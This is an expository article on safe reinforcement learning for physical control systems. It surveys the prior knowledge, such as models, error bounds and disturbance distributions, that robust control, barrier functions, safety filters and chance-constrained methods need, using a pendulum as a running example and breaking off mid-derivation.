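# Partial Prior Knowledge of a Plant and Its Disturbances in Safe Reinforcement Learning

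## Why safe learning needs prior knowledge

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number that scores the result, either as a reward or as a cost. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to improve the total. Control engineers call the physical system that the agent acts on, such as a robot arm or a drone, the plant or the controlled object. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn while keeping the plant out of dangerous states, both during and after training.

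Exploration is risky because the agent has to try actions with unknown results to find better ones. Many algorithms explore by adding random noise to the action that the current policy recommends, or by occasionally replacing it with a random one. A bad trial in a simulator only requires a restart, but a bad trial on a real helicopter can destroy it. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that an agent exploring at random has to enter a bad state before it can label the state as bad. They concluded that no agent can avoid such states in a high-risk environment without some prior knowledge of the task.

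### The plant, the disturbance and a pendulum

A common way to describe a plant is an equation that gives its next state:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k)

Here k counts time steps. The state x(k) is the list of numbers that describes the plant at step k, and the input u(k) is the agent's action. The function f, called the dynamics, is the fixed rule that determines the next state from the current state and input. The last term, w(k), is the disturbance, an outside influence such as wind that the controller does not choose.

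The running example is a simulated pendulum from *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance* (Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022), which adds a disturbance to a standard test problem from the OpenAI Gym software library. A motor applies torque to a rod at its pivot. The state is the rod's angle and rotating speed, and the input is the torque. The rod starts at rest, hanging straight down, and the agent has to swing it up and hold it upright. At every step, a random push slightly shifts both the angle and the speed. The safety constraint limits the rod's speed to 6 radians per second in either direction, just under one revolution per second. The safe set, meaning the states that satisfy the constraint, therefore contains every angle but only speeds within the limit. The agent is penalized for every step the rod spends away from upright, which gives it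 a reason to swing fast and so to run close to the limit.

An agent that starts with no knowledge of this pendulum knows neither f nor w(k). The first, f, covers the pull of gravity at each angle and the effect of each torque. These stay the same from one step to the next, so repeated trials narrow down what f can be. The second, w(k), is a push that takes a new value at every step. A thousand recorded pushes give a good estimate of their average and spread, but if the pushes are independent, they don't help predict the next one. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) models this difference. Its agent keeps a set of plausible models of f and narrows it as data come in, while a noise term of fixed variance remains in the equation. Even perfect knowledge of f therefore leaves some risk. For example, a rod turning at 5.9 radians per second breaks the limit if the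 next push adds 0.2.

The designer partly chooses which effects belong to f and which to w. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) put everything their drone model leaves out into a "disturbance" that depends only on the drone's state. The drone can learn this disturbance from flight data because it is a fixed function, unlike a random gust. If the designer treats the same effect as pure noise, the drone cannot reduce its uncertainty about that effect by learning.

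### Two plants that fit the same data

Suppose the agent has run the pendulum for a while and recorded each state, the torque it applied and the state that followed. The speed is now 5 radians per second, and the agent is considering a torque it has never applied in this state. If we ignore the random pushes, two plants could both fit this record even though the new torque would raise the speed to 5.5 on one and to 7 on the other.

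Both plants reproduce the record exactly, so any procedure that classifies the torque from the record alone must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them. More data do not help unless they include this torque in this state. The only measurement certain to settle the question is the trial that the agent was meant to check for safety beforehand. The same argument applies to switching the motor off, and to the first step, when the record is empty.

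van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) give a general form of this argument in *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*. They assume that the true system belongs to a class of models, and consider every model in that class that could have produced the data. An engineer cannot tell the true system apart from the others in this consistent set using the data alone, and so can conclude that the system has a property only if every model in the set has it.

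*Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The plant has two state variables and follows the linear rule x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where A is a two-by-two matrix and B is the column (0, 1). From the state (1, 0), an input of 1 leads to (0, 1). This observation fits both the true A, whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top right corner, and an A made up entirely of zeros. Inputs can steer the plant to any state if A is the true matrix, but if A is zero, the first state variable is 0 after every step, whatever the input. Two more steps, with inputs 0 and 2, identify the plant uniquely.

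The data settled the question there only because Zhang and colleagues had already assumed a linear plant with two state variables and noise-free measurements. Without linearity, infinitely many plants fit the same three transitions. Assumptions and extra data both remove candidate plants from the consistent set, but only assumptions can do so before the first trial. In the pendulum example, a designer who knows that a small change in torque can change the next speed only slightly can rule out the plant that jumps to 7, provided the agent has already tried a similar torque in a similar state.

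*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls safety without prior knowledge generally "ill-posed", because nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. The paper's own algorithm relies on a smoothness assumption. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, likewise traces every safety guarantee to the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. Fisac and colleagues observe that a robot's designer always knows something about its dynamics, though few designers can safely claim to know them perfectly.

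This argument applies only to safety from the first trial onward. An agent that can survive damage and notice it can learn from that damage what is dangerous. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) describes an agent that receives a yes-or-no damage signal whenever it violates a constraint. The agent identifies all the unsafe actions in finite expected time, so its exposure to damage eventually ends.

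An agent cannot rely on learning from its mistakes when the damage is permanent. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, which makes every mistake recoverable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption. It considers agents that are certain to approach optimal behavior in every environment a computer could simulate, which requires them to keep trying everything. Assuming that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever, it proves that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or be incapacitated, meaning that it reaches a condition where nothing it does could destroy it. The theorem covers agents that cannot rule out any of these environments in advance, whereas an engineer working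 with a pendulum can use prior knowledge to rule out nearly all of them.

### What a designer can supply

Designers bring several kinds of knowledge to a plant. In the table below, a nominal model is the set of approximate equations the designer writes down before learning starts.

| Prior knowledge | On the pendulum | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Equations of the plant | The law of motion of a rod under gravity and torque | Excludes plants of any other form |
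| An error bound on a nominal model | A simple model that ignores gravity, plus the most that gravity can change the speed in one step | Excludes plants further from the model than the bound |
| Smoothness | A limit on how much the next speed can change when the angle or torque changes slightly | Excludes sudden jumps between tried and untried actions |
| A bound or distribution for the disturbance | The largest possible push, or the average and spread of the pushes | Excludes pushes that are larger, or more often large, than stated |
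| A safe starting policy | A controller that brakes the rod | Gives the agent one behavior it may use from the start |
| Recorded data | Logs of earlier runs | Exclude plants that disagree with the logs |

Methods usually combine several of these kinds of knowledge. Okawa and colleagues need a linear nominal model, an error bound and the distribution of the disturbance. Wendl and colleagues assume smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise and a cautious policy that is safe under every model they consider plausible at the outset. One kind can also produce another. A simulator supplies a nominal model, and a designer who can bound the gap between simulation and reality can use the simulator to train a cautious starting policy before the agent acts on the real plant.

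Recorded data are the weakest form of prior knowledge on their own, because a log covers only the situations it contains. To extend it to new situations, the designer must also assume that the plant behaves smoothly or know the form of its equations. This dependence can be easy to miss in methods such as García and Fernández's, where the agent explores by adding small amounts of noise to a safe baseline policy and returns to the baseline whenever it strays too far from the states in its memory. They define "too far" as a fixed distance and suppose that no dangerous state lies within that distance of a remembered one, thereby assuming a limit on how abruptly danger can begin.

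*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how a known safe policy helps an agent whose expected safety cost is limited in each episode (one run from start to finish). If the agent knows a policy that stays strictly below the limit, it can learn with zero violation, with probability as high as the designer likes. If it knows only that such a policy exists and what that policy's safety cost would be, a second algorithm keeps the total violation below a fixed ceiling however many episodes follow, but does not bring it to zero. In both cases, the reward lost to learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

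### What "safe" can mean

Zero violation, in that result, means that the expected cost never exceeds the budget. A single run may still exceed it. Papers on safe learning use the word "safe" for guarantees of very different strength, and most of them are versions of these four:

- **No violation.** The state stays in the safe set at every step, for every disturbance that the assumptions permit.
- **A probability at each step.** For each step k taken separately, the chance that x(k) lies in the safe set is at least some number η. A requirement of this sort, that a safety condition hold with at least a stated probability, is a chance constraint.
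- **A probability over the whole run.** The chance that the state stays in the safe set at all steps from 1 to T is at least η. This is a joint chance constraint.
- **A budget for expected cost.** Each step carries a safety cost, for example 1 if the state is outside the safe set and 0 otherwise, and the average total per run must not exceed a number d.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven formulations, some of which differ only in whether the permitted cost may change over time. Brunke and colleagues rank a guarantee that the constraints always hold highest, and class a limit on expected cost with the methods that only encourage safety. The highest guarantee is impossible for the pendulum because the pushes on it follow a normal distribution and so can be arbitrarily large.

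Okawa and colleagues instead require the second guarantee, with η set to 95% at each of 100 steps. This allows a 5% chance of violation at every step, or an average of five violations per run. The guarantee doesn't specify how those violations are distributed across runs. If they were independent, about 0.6% of runs (0.95 to the power of 100) would have no violations. If they were all concentrated in one run out of twenty, 95% of runs would have none. If every run had exactly five, at random steps, no run would be free of violations, and the pendulum would still meet the requirement.

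A 95% guarantee over the whole run implies 95% at each step, which in turn implies at most five expected violations per run. Neither converse holds. A limit of five expected violations, for example, would allow the rod to break the safety limit at steps 1 to 5 of every run. A much stricter limit on expected violations can still guarantee safety over the whole run. Wachi and colleagues describe an inequality that earlier work used for this purpose: the chance of at least one violation in a run is never more than the expected number of violations. To guarantee 95% clean runs this way, the designer has to reduce expected violations from 5 to 0.05, for example by requiring 99.95% at each step.

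Whole-run guarantees have their own weakness, since an optimizer may use the permitted failures to lower its average cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows this in one test environment with a controller computed under a standard joint chance constraint. Runs that broke the constraint had an average cost of 0.96, compared with 16.38 for runs that kept it, and the controller broke it as often as was allowed. Optimizing cost only over the safe runs raised the average for unsafe runs to 6.85 and hardly changed the average for safe runs, at 16.23.

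Many learning methods add a second probability, which concerns the agent's knowledge of the plant. Vignola and colleagues require the expected cost to stay within budget in every training episode, and they prove that their algorithm achieves this with high probability. That probability is the chance that the agent's models capture the true plant well enough, not the chance that an episode is free of violations. With a budget of five violated steps, a pendulum that broke its speed limit on five steps of every episode would still comply.

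## A full model with hard bounds on what is unknown

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that plans for the worst case the designer considers possible. It requires the most prior knowledge of a learning agent, which must start with the equations of the plant and a hard bound on everything those equations leave out.

The case for this position rests on what engineers know about the systems they build. A drone's builders choose its motors and weigh its parts, and they know the form of its equations from mechanics. Often they lack only a few constants, such as the payload or a damping coefficient. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* that engineers can get conservative ranges for such constants from test data, specifications or physical limits.

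If the disturbance and the model error are both bounded, a proof of safety can cover every case. The pendulum's pushes have no bound, so the designer can promise safety only with some probability. The examples below therefore replace them with pushes that change the speed by at most 0.1 radians per second. Whether real disturbances are bounded is a separate dispute. The examples use the default settings of the Gym pendulum: a rod of one meter and one kilogram, steps of 0.05 seconds, and a motor limited to 2 newton-meters of torque. In one step, full torque changes the speed by 0.3 radians per second, and gravity can change it by up to 0.75.

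### Robust invariant sets

A rod within the speed limit may already be moving too fast for the motor to keep it there. For example, if the rod passes through upright at 4 radians per second, gravity will accelerate it to about 6.4 on the way down, above the limit of 6, even if the motor brakes at full torque and no push occurs. The motor can prevent a violation only if the rod passes upright at about 3.4 radians per second or less.

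A robust invariant set leaves out such doomed states. It is a part Ω of the safe set with the following property: for every state x in Ω, the controller has a permitted input u such that

f(x, u) + w lies in Ω for every w in W

where W is the set of disturbances that the designer allows for. An agent that starts in Ω and always picks such an input never leaves. Apart from that rule it may explore however it likes.

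A recursion finds the largest set of this kind. It starts with Ω(0), the whole safe set, and repeats one step:

Ω(i+1) = all x in Ω(i) for which some permitted u puts f(x, u) + w in Ω(i) for every w in W

Each pass removes the states from which the disturbance could force the plant out of the current set one step later. Under mild technical conditions, the shrinking sets converge to the largest robust invariant set. The designer must know f, the input limits and W to run the recursion. The agent must also be able to measure the state.

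The pendulum shows why robust control needs the equations as well as the bound. If the designer leaves gravity out of the model, it has to be treated as an unknown change in speed of up to 0.75 per step. In the worst case this change always points the same way, and the motor can cancel only 0.3 of it. The first pass cuts the permitted speed from 6 to 5.55, the second cuts it to 5.1, and the thirteenth leaves no states, so the designer can't certify even a rod that hangs at rest. If the model includes gravity, the unknown part shrinks to the pushes of 0.1, which the motor can easily cancel. A stronger motor would also solve the problem, since 15 newton-meters of torque can change the speed by 2.25 per step.

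### Tube-based model predictive control

A model predictive controller plans several steps ahead with a model of the plant, applies only the first input, and then plans again from the new state. The tube-based version surrounds the plan with a region, the tube, that contains every state the disturbance could push the plant into.

The standard construction uses a linear nominal model, z(i+1) = Az(i) + Bv(i), where z is the planned state and v the planned input. The controller applies the planned input plus a correction, u(i) = v(i) + K(x(i) − z(i)), where the matrix K turns the deviation from the plan into a change of input. The deviation then obeys e(i+1) = (A + BK)e(i) + w(i), and the set R(i) of possible deviations after i steps follows the recursion

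R(0) = {0}, R(i+1) = (A + BK)R(i) ⊕ W

where ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. The planner keeps z(i) far enough inside the safe set that no deviation in R(i) can cause a violation, and it holds back enough input for the corrections. The plan must also end inside a robust invariant set, with the same kind of margin. This last condition means that the controller can always extend an old plan by one step, so it never runs out of safe plans.

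We can consider only the pendulum's speed, treat the effect of gravity as known, and choose a correction that halves any deviation at each step. With pushes of at most 0.1, the deviation is at most 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and it never exceeds 0.2. The plan must therefore keep the speed below 5.9 one step ahead and below 5.85 two steps ahead, but no step requires a limit below 5.8. The corrections can use up to 0.67 newton-meters of torque, which leaves 1.33 for the plan. The designer needs A, B, a K that makes deviations die out, and a W large enough to cover both the model error and the disturbance.

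Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, added learning to this scheme without weakening its guarantee. They write the plant as x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + g(x(k), u(k)) and require the unknown part g to stay in a known bounded set W for every permitted state and input. Their controller uses the linear model and W to determine which plans are safe, then uses a second model, which adds a learned estimate of g, to choose the safe plan that minimizes the control objective. They prove that if a safe plan exists now, the next state will satisfy the constraints and a safe plan will exist there too. The proof does not depend on the accuracy of the learned model, which could be a neural network or any other estimator.

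Aswani and colleagues kept the learned model out of the safety constraints because it might be wrong, and because allowing for its worst error would mean tightening the constraints by more than W alone requires.

In a single room, the method cut the energy used for heating and cooling by up to 30% on warm days and up to 70% on cooler days, compared with the existing thermostat control. On a small four-rotor helicopter, the learning component was deliberately made unstable so that it would learn a bad model, and the controller still prevented crashes into the ground. In a simulation of a jet engine's compressor, the method settled faster than predictive control with the linear model alone and did as well as predictive control with the true nonlinear equations. However, each decision took 0.9 seconds to compute, much longer than the simulated time step of 0.01 seconds.

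In the compressor test, Aswani and colleagues derived the set W from the true nonlinear equations and then added a safety margin chosen by judgment. The controller itself used only a linear model and this bound, but obtaining the bound in this test required the full model. Aswani and colleagues correctly call the existence of a bound unrestrictive, because any continuous g is bounded when the states and inputs are, but the controller needs the bound's actual value.

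### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

With a linear model, W must cover all of the plant's nonlinearity, which can make the bound very loose. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability uses the nonlinear equations directly and computes the largest robust invariant set by treating control as a game between the controller and the disturbance.

The designer first picks a function h(x) that measures the safety margin and is negative outside the safe set. For the pendulum, h(x) can be 6 minus the absolute speed. The controller tries to keep the smallest margin of the whole run as large as possible, and the disturbance acts as an opponent that tries to make it as small as possible. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that results from x when both sides play perfectly. In discrete time, it is the limit of the recursion

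V(0)(x) = h(x), V(i+1)(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over w of V(i)(f(x, u) + w) }

The inner minimum means that the disturbance responds after the controller has committed itself, which is the least favorable order for the controller. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation,

min{ h(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · F(x, u, w) } = 0

where F gives the rate of change of the state, ∇V is the gradient of V, and the computation runs backward in time from V = h.

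The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest robust invariant set. For the rod that passes upright at 4 radians per second, V is about −0.4 even without pushes. A learning agent can act freely while V is well above zero, but when V approaches zero, the controller has to apply the input that achieves the maximum. Fisac and colleagues used this scheme for their drone. They estimated the disturbance range from flight data and checked online for data that contradicted the model.

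The designer must know the equations, the input limits and the range of the disturbance, as for any robust invariant set. V is hard to compute for systems with many state variables, because the usual solvers store it on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the pendulum and 10^20 for a drone with ten state variables.

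### Control barrier functions

With a control barrier function, the designer can check safety one action at a time instead of solving a game over the whole state space. The function h again measures the safety margin, and the controller limits how quickly the margin may shrink. In discrete time, the condition on the next state is

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − η) h(x(k))

with η between 0 and 1. Suppose η is 0.2 and the rod turns at 5 radians per second, so that its margin is 1. The next margin must be at least 0.8, which means that the speed may rise to 5.2 at most. As the margin approaches zero, so does the amount by which it may shrink. If the plant starts with h ≥ 0 and the controller meets the condition at every step, h never becomes negative.

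Most work on barrier functions assumes a plant whose equations are control-affine, meaning that the input enters linearly: dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The term f, called the drift, describes how the plant moves without any input, and g describes the effect of the input. The condition in continuous time is

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where the left side is the rate at which the margin changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Since u enters linearly, a computer can quickly find the permitted input closest to the one the learning agent proposed. This calculation is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem, and a component that performs it is one kind of safety filter.

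If a disturbance or model error has a hard bound, the condition needs an added margin. With pushes of at most 0.1, the filter in the example has to aim for a speed of at most 5.1 instead of 5.2. The designer must know f, g and the bound on the remainder, and must also have a valid h, which means there is always a permitted input that satisfies the condition. The obvious h for the pendulum is not valid, because if the rod turns at 5.9 as it falls through horizontal, gravity adds 0.75 to the speed, the motor can remove only 0.3, and no available torque satisfies the condition.

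A valid h is equivalent to an invariant set, so finding an invariant set is still difficult with barrier functions. One solution is to start from a backup controller that the designer has proved can hold the plant in some small region, for example around an equilibrium. A computer then simulates the plant under this controller from the current state. If the simulation reaches the small region in time without violating a constraint, the current state belongs to a larger invariant set, which the designer doesn't have to write down.

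In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train the backup controller itself with reinforcement learning. They reward it for returning to the small region quickly and safely, because a better backup controller makes the invariant set larger. They then train a second policy for the actual task, with the barrier conditions built in as its last layer. The trained backup controller needs no separate proof because the simulation tests it again at every state.

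Yun and colleagues tested the method on a drone with ten state variables. The drone had to follow a looping path, part of which lay above a forbidden ceiling. The method was safe in all 10,000 test episodes, with an average position error of 0.59 meters. A hand-designed backup controller was equally safe but had an error of 1.34 meters, and a conventional barrier function had an error of 3.71 meters. When the team removed the safety layer after training, no episode was safe. In a separate test on a three-variable vehicle model, the learned invariant set covered 98.18% of the set computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, measured on a slice of the state space at one speed.

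These are strong results for the full-model position. The guarantee assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and exactly known, so the bound on the unknown part is zero.

### Predictive safety filters

A filter can also search for a new backup plan at every step instead of relying on a fixed backup controller. Wabersich and Zeilinger did this for linear plants with additive disturbances in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), using robust predictive control to prove that the constraints hold at all times. They extended the idea to nonlinear plants in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018).

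The learning algorithm proposes an input, and the filter searches for an N-step plan whose first input is as close to the proposal as possible. The planned states must satisfy tightened constraints, and the plan must end in a terminal set where a known controller keeps the plant safe. If such a plan exists, the filter applies its first input, which is the proposal itself whenever the proposal is safe. Otherwise, the filter falls back on the last successful plan, now one step shorter, and replans along its remaining steps. If it finds no new full-length plan before those steps run out, the plant has reached the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

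The margin grows along the plan, because model errors accumulate. At step i, the filter reduces each limit by the fraction

ε(i) = ε (1 − √ρ^i) / (1 − √ρ)

where ε reflects the size of the errors and ρ, a number below 1, describes how quickly feedback can bring the plant back to the plan. The designer has to supply the model, a bound on its error, the terminal set with its controller, and evidence that feedback can correct deviations at the rate ρ. In the nonlinear version, the bound on the model error holds only with a stated probability, and so does the guarantee.

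Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the nonlinear filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without passing 185 degrees, where upright is 180. With the filter, the learning algorithm learned the task in eight episodes and never violated the constraints, which it did when run without the filter. With their settings of ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and 20 steps, the formula shrinks each limit to about 62% of its original value by the end of the plan. They chose ε and ρ by running random simulations. They prove only that for every ε some sufficiently small model error is tolerable, without giving a value for that error.

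The terminal set in this test was a region around the hanging position, so the agent could approach the upright position only while the filter could still return the system to that region. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, cautioned that such filters can fail when the system deviates slightly from the assumed model, and added a recovery procedure.

### Learning the drift, and then the effect of the input

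Aswani and colleagues kept the learned model away from the safety constraints. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, put it inside them, so that the constraints could loosen as the agent learned. They write the plant as

s(t+1) = f(s(t)) + g(s(t))a(t) + d(s(t))

where s is the state, a is the action, and f and g form the nominal model. The unknown part d depends only on the state. The agent therefore has to learn how the plant moves without input, while the effect of the input must be known.

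They estimate d with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction μ(s) and an uncertainty σ(s) at every state. For a barrier function of the form h(s) = p · s + q, the filter requires

p · (f(s) + g(s)a + μ(s)) − k |p| · σ(s) + q ≥ (1 − η) h(s)

The σ term makes the filter account for the worst d within k standard deviations of the prediction, where k = 2 corresponds to 95% confidence. Data reduce σ, so the filter permits more actions over time. If no action meets the condition, the filter selects the one that violates it least. The plant stays safe with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the true d lies outside the assumed range. Cheng and colleagues note that this probability becomes 1 only if the dynamics have no uncertainty.

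The filter also guides the learning. An ordinary filter corrects the agent's actions, but the agent keeps improving a policy it never carries out. Cheng and colleagues add the earlier corrections to the policy, using a neural network to approximate their sum, so each update starts from the behavior applied to the plant.

They combined the filter with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, and tested both on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The pendulum's true mass and length were both 1, but the nominal model set both to 1.4. Neither algorithm left the safe region during training with the filter, while both violated the limit severely without it. At first the filter held the rod near the edge of the safe region, but by the last iteration it no longer had to intervene.

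The second test simulated five cars in a line. The agent controlled the fourth and had to save fuel while keeping a distance of at least 2 meters. No run with the filter broke this limit, but almost all runs without it had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never learned to drive well in this task, with or without the filter, but the filter still kept it safe.

The pendulum test violates the method's assumption that model error depends only on the state. Torque changes the rod's speed at a rate proportional to 3/(ml²), where m is the rod's mass and l its length. This factor is 3 for the true pendulum and about 1.09 for the nominal model, so torque has nearly three times the effect the filter assumes, and the resulting error depends on the action. The test is evidence that the filter can work when its assumption fails, but the proof does not explain why it worked in this case.

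Many methods treat the effect of the input as known. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) assumes known matrices A and B and an unknown remainder that depends only on the state. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) likewise learns an unknown drift with a Gaussian process and keeps the state in the safe set with high probability.

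Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, criticize this assumption in the work of Cheng and colleagues, among others, and learn the effect of the input as well. They fit the unknown part, d(x, u), with a model that is linear in u by construction. This keeps the filter's calculation convex, so a computer can solve it quickly and reliably. The calculation takes about 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 milliseconds for a learned model without that structure. The filter sets its safety margin by adaptive conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that bases the margin on the model's past errors and updates it as new errors come in.

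A barrier function with an error margin was tested in 100 simulated experiments on each of two plants. An experiment counted as safe only if no training episode contained a violation. On a cart that balances a pole, where the model had wrong values for both masses and the pole's length, all 100 experiments were safe with the margin and 19 were safe without it. On a drone, where the model had the wrong mass and omitted wind, 98 were safe with the margin and none without it.

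The method gives up the hard guarantee. Its margin comes from errors that the agent has already made, so it can be too small when the plant enters a new situation. The method also allows a 2% chance of failure at each step, which would permit far more failures than the two observed in 100 long experiments.

Daş and colleagues learn the effect of the input without a probability of failure, but they assume more about the plant. They know the form of every term in the equations and a range for each constant whose value is unknown. One such constant is a drone's mass, which determines how much acceleration a given thrust produces. An estimator narrows the ranges during flight, and the filter simulates a backup controller with the current estimates and adds a margin for the remaining error. In their simulation, the drone was about 59% heavier than in the nominal model and had five other uncertain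 constants. A filter that used the nominal model reacted too late and let the drone fly too low, while theirs kept it safe. However, the model contains no wind or other outside disturbance, and the estimator's error bounds depend on that absence.

### Using data to shrink the bounds

The standard objection to hard bounds is that they make a controller too cautious. A controller that always prepares for the worst mass, friction and gust gives up performance to guard against combinations that may never occur. The objection has some force against the scheme of Aswani and colleagues, where W stays the same however much the agent learns.

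Defenders of robust control reply that measurements can tighten the bound on a constant. Suppose the designer knows only that each newton-meter of torque changes the pendulum's speed by between 0.05 and 0.25 per step. The agent applies 2 newton-meters and, after subtracting the effect of gravity, sees the speed rise by 0.35. The push contributed between −0.1 and 0.1 of this, so the torque contributed between 0.25 and 0.45, or between 0.125 and 0.225 per newton-meter. This one measurement halves the range, and the true value is still certain to lie inside it.

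The agent could have predicted part of this result. Whatever the push turns out to be, a torque of 2 always leaves a range no wider than 0.1, because the uncertainty of 0.2 in the speed is divided by the torque. A torque of 0.5 leaves a range of up to 0.4, so the agent might learn nothing from it. *Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) builds this kind of forecast into tube-based control. Earlier adaptive controllers updated their bounds after each measurement but planned as if the current bounds would not change. The new controller calculates the most uncertainty that could remain after each planned step and narrows the later parts of the tube accordingly. It can also favor movements that reveal more about the plant.

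Their update never widens the range of possible values for any constant, and it always keeps the true value inside that range, provided the disturbance stays within its assumed bound. Srinivasan and colleagues applied the method to a model of a four-legged robot with 61 state variables and eight unknown damping constants, and to a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone. The drone learned in flight how much acceleration its thrust produced. Cheng and colleagues had to assume that this effect of the input was already known.

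However, data cannot narrow the range of the next push, and the initial ranges determine how cautious the controller must be when learning begins. Daş and colleagues require a backup controller that works for every combination of constants in those ranges. They acknowledge that their filter may find no acceptable input at the start, when its margins are largest, in which case the backup controller flies the drone.

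## A rough linear model, an error bound and a known disturbance distribution

Robust control can prove that a plant never leaves its safe set only if the disturbance has a known maximum size. The method of Okawa and colleagues, whose pendulum is the running example, does not need that maximum. It needs a rough linear model of the plant, a bound on the model's error and the probability distribution of the disturbance. With these, it keeps the state in the safe set with at least a chosen probability η at every step.

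Aswani and colleagues also started from a linear model with a bounded remainder, but their bound had to cover the disturbance too. Here the disturbance can be arbitrarily large, though large values are rare. The designer also doesn't compute an invariant set, and the agent checks only one step ahead while exploring.

Okawa and colleagues point out that many competing methods need pretraining or an initially safe policy, and do not explain how to find such a policy. Their method needs neither, and the agent does not have to learn an accurate model of the plant. Any reinforcement learning algorithm that handles continuous actions can supply the policy.

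### The four assumptions

The plant follows the equation

x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + G(x(k))u(k) + w(k)

where the designer does not know the functions f and G. The safe set consists of all states that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, h_j · x ≤ d_j. The pendulum has two of them, one for a speed of at most 6 and one for a speed of at least −6. The method rests on four assumptions:

1. The designer knows matrices A and B such that Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k) approximates the next state.
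2. The disturbance follows a normal distribution with known mean μ_w and known covariance Σ_w, and it is uncorrelated with the noise that the agent adds to explore.
3. The designer knows how large the approximation error e(x, u) = f(x) + G(x)u − (Ax + Bu) can become. For each constraint, a number δ_j is at least as large as |h_j · e(x, u)| for every state and every input. A second number, Δ_j, plays the same role for |h_j · (A^(τ−1) + … + A + I)e(x, u)|, which stands for the error accumulated over τ steps.
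4. The input affects every constraint within one step, so h_j · B is never zero.

For the pendulum, the linear model adds 0.05 times the speed to the angle and 0.15 times the torque to the speed. The factor 0.05 is the time step, and 0.15 follows from the time step and the rod's mass and length. The model leaves out gravity, so gravity is the whole approximation error. Gravity changes the speed by at most 0.05 × 3 × 9.8 / 2 = 0.735 radians per second in one step, so δ = 0.735, and by at most twice that in two steps, so Δ = 1.47. (The earlier examples used 0.75 because the standard environment sets gravity to 10, as Gymnasium's *Pendulum* page documents.) The push on the speed has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The push on the angle has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05.

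The fourth assumption limits which constraints the method can handle. Torque changes the rod's speed immediately but its angle only one step later. The method therefore cannot be used to keep the rod from passing a certain angle, although Wabersich and Zeilinger did this with their filter.

### From a probability to an inequality

Because the disturbance is normally distributed, the requirement that the chance of a violation be small enough can be converted into an inequality between known numbers. A computer can check this inequality, but it cannot check the original requirement directly.

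Suppose the policy recommends the input v and the agent adds exploration noise ε, which is normal with mean zero and covariance Σ. The linear model then predicts the next state

x̂ = Ax(k) + Bv + μ_w

For a single constraint h · x ≤ d, the true next state satisfies

h · x(k+1) = h · x̂ + h · e + h · (Bε + w(k) − μ_w)

The last term is random. It is a sum of two uncorrelated normal variables with mean zero, so it is itself normal with mean zero, and its variance is

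s² = hᵀ(BΣBᵀ + Σ_w)h

The error term h · e is unknown and may even depend on the random input, but it never exceeds δ. If we replace it by δ, the constraint becomes harder to satisfy, so the resulting probability is a safe underestimate:

P(h · x(k+1) ≤ d) ≥ Φ((d − h · x̂ − δ)/s)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The right side is at least q exactly when

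d − h · x̂ − δ ≥ Φ⁻¹(q) · s

The left side is the distance between the predicted state and the limit, minus the worst-case model error. It must be at least Φ⁻¹(q) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹(q) is a normal quantile that depends only on the required probability.

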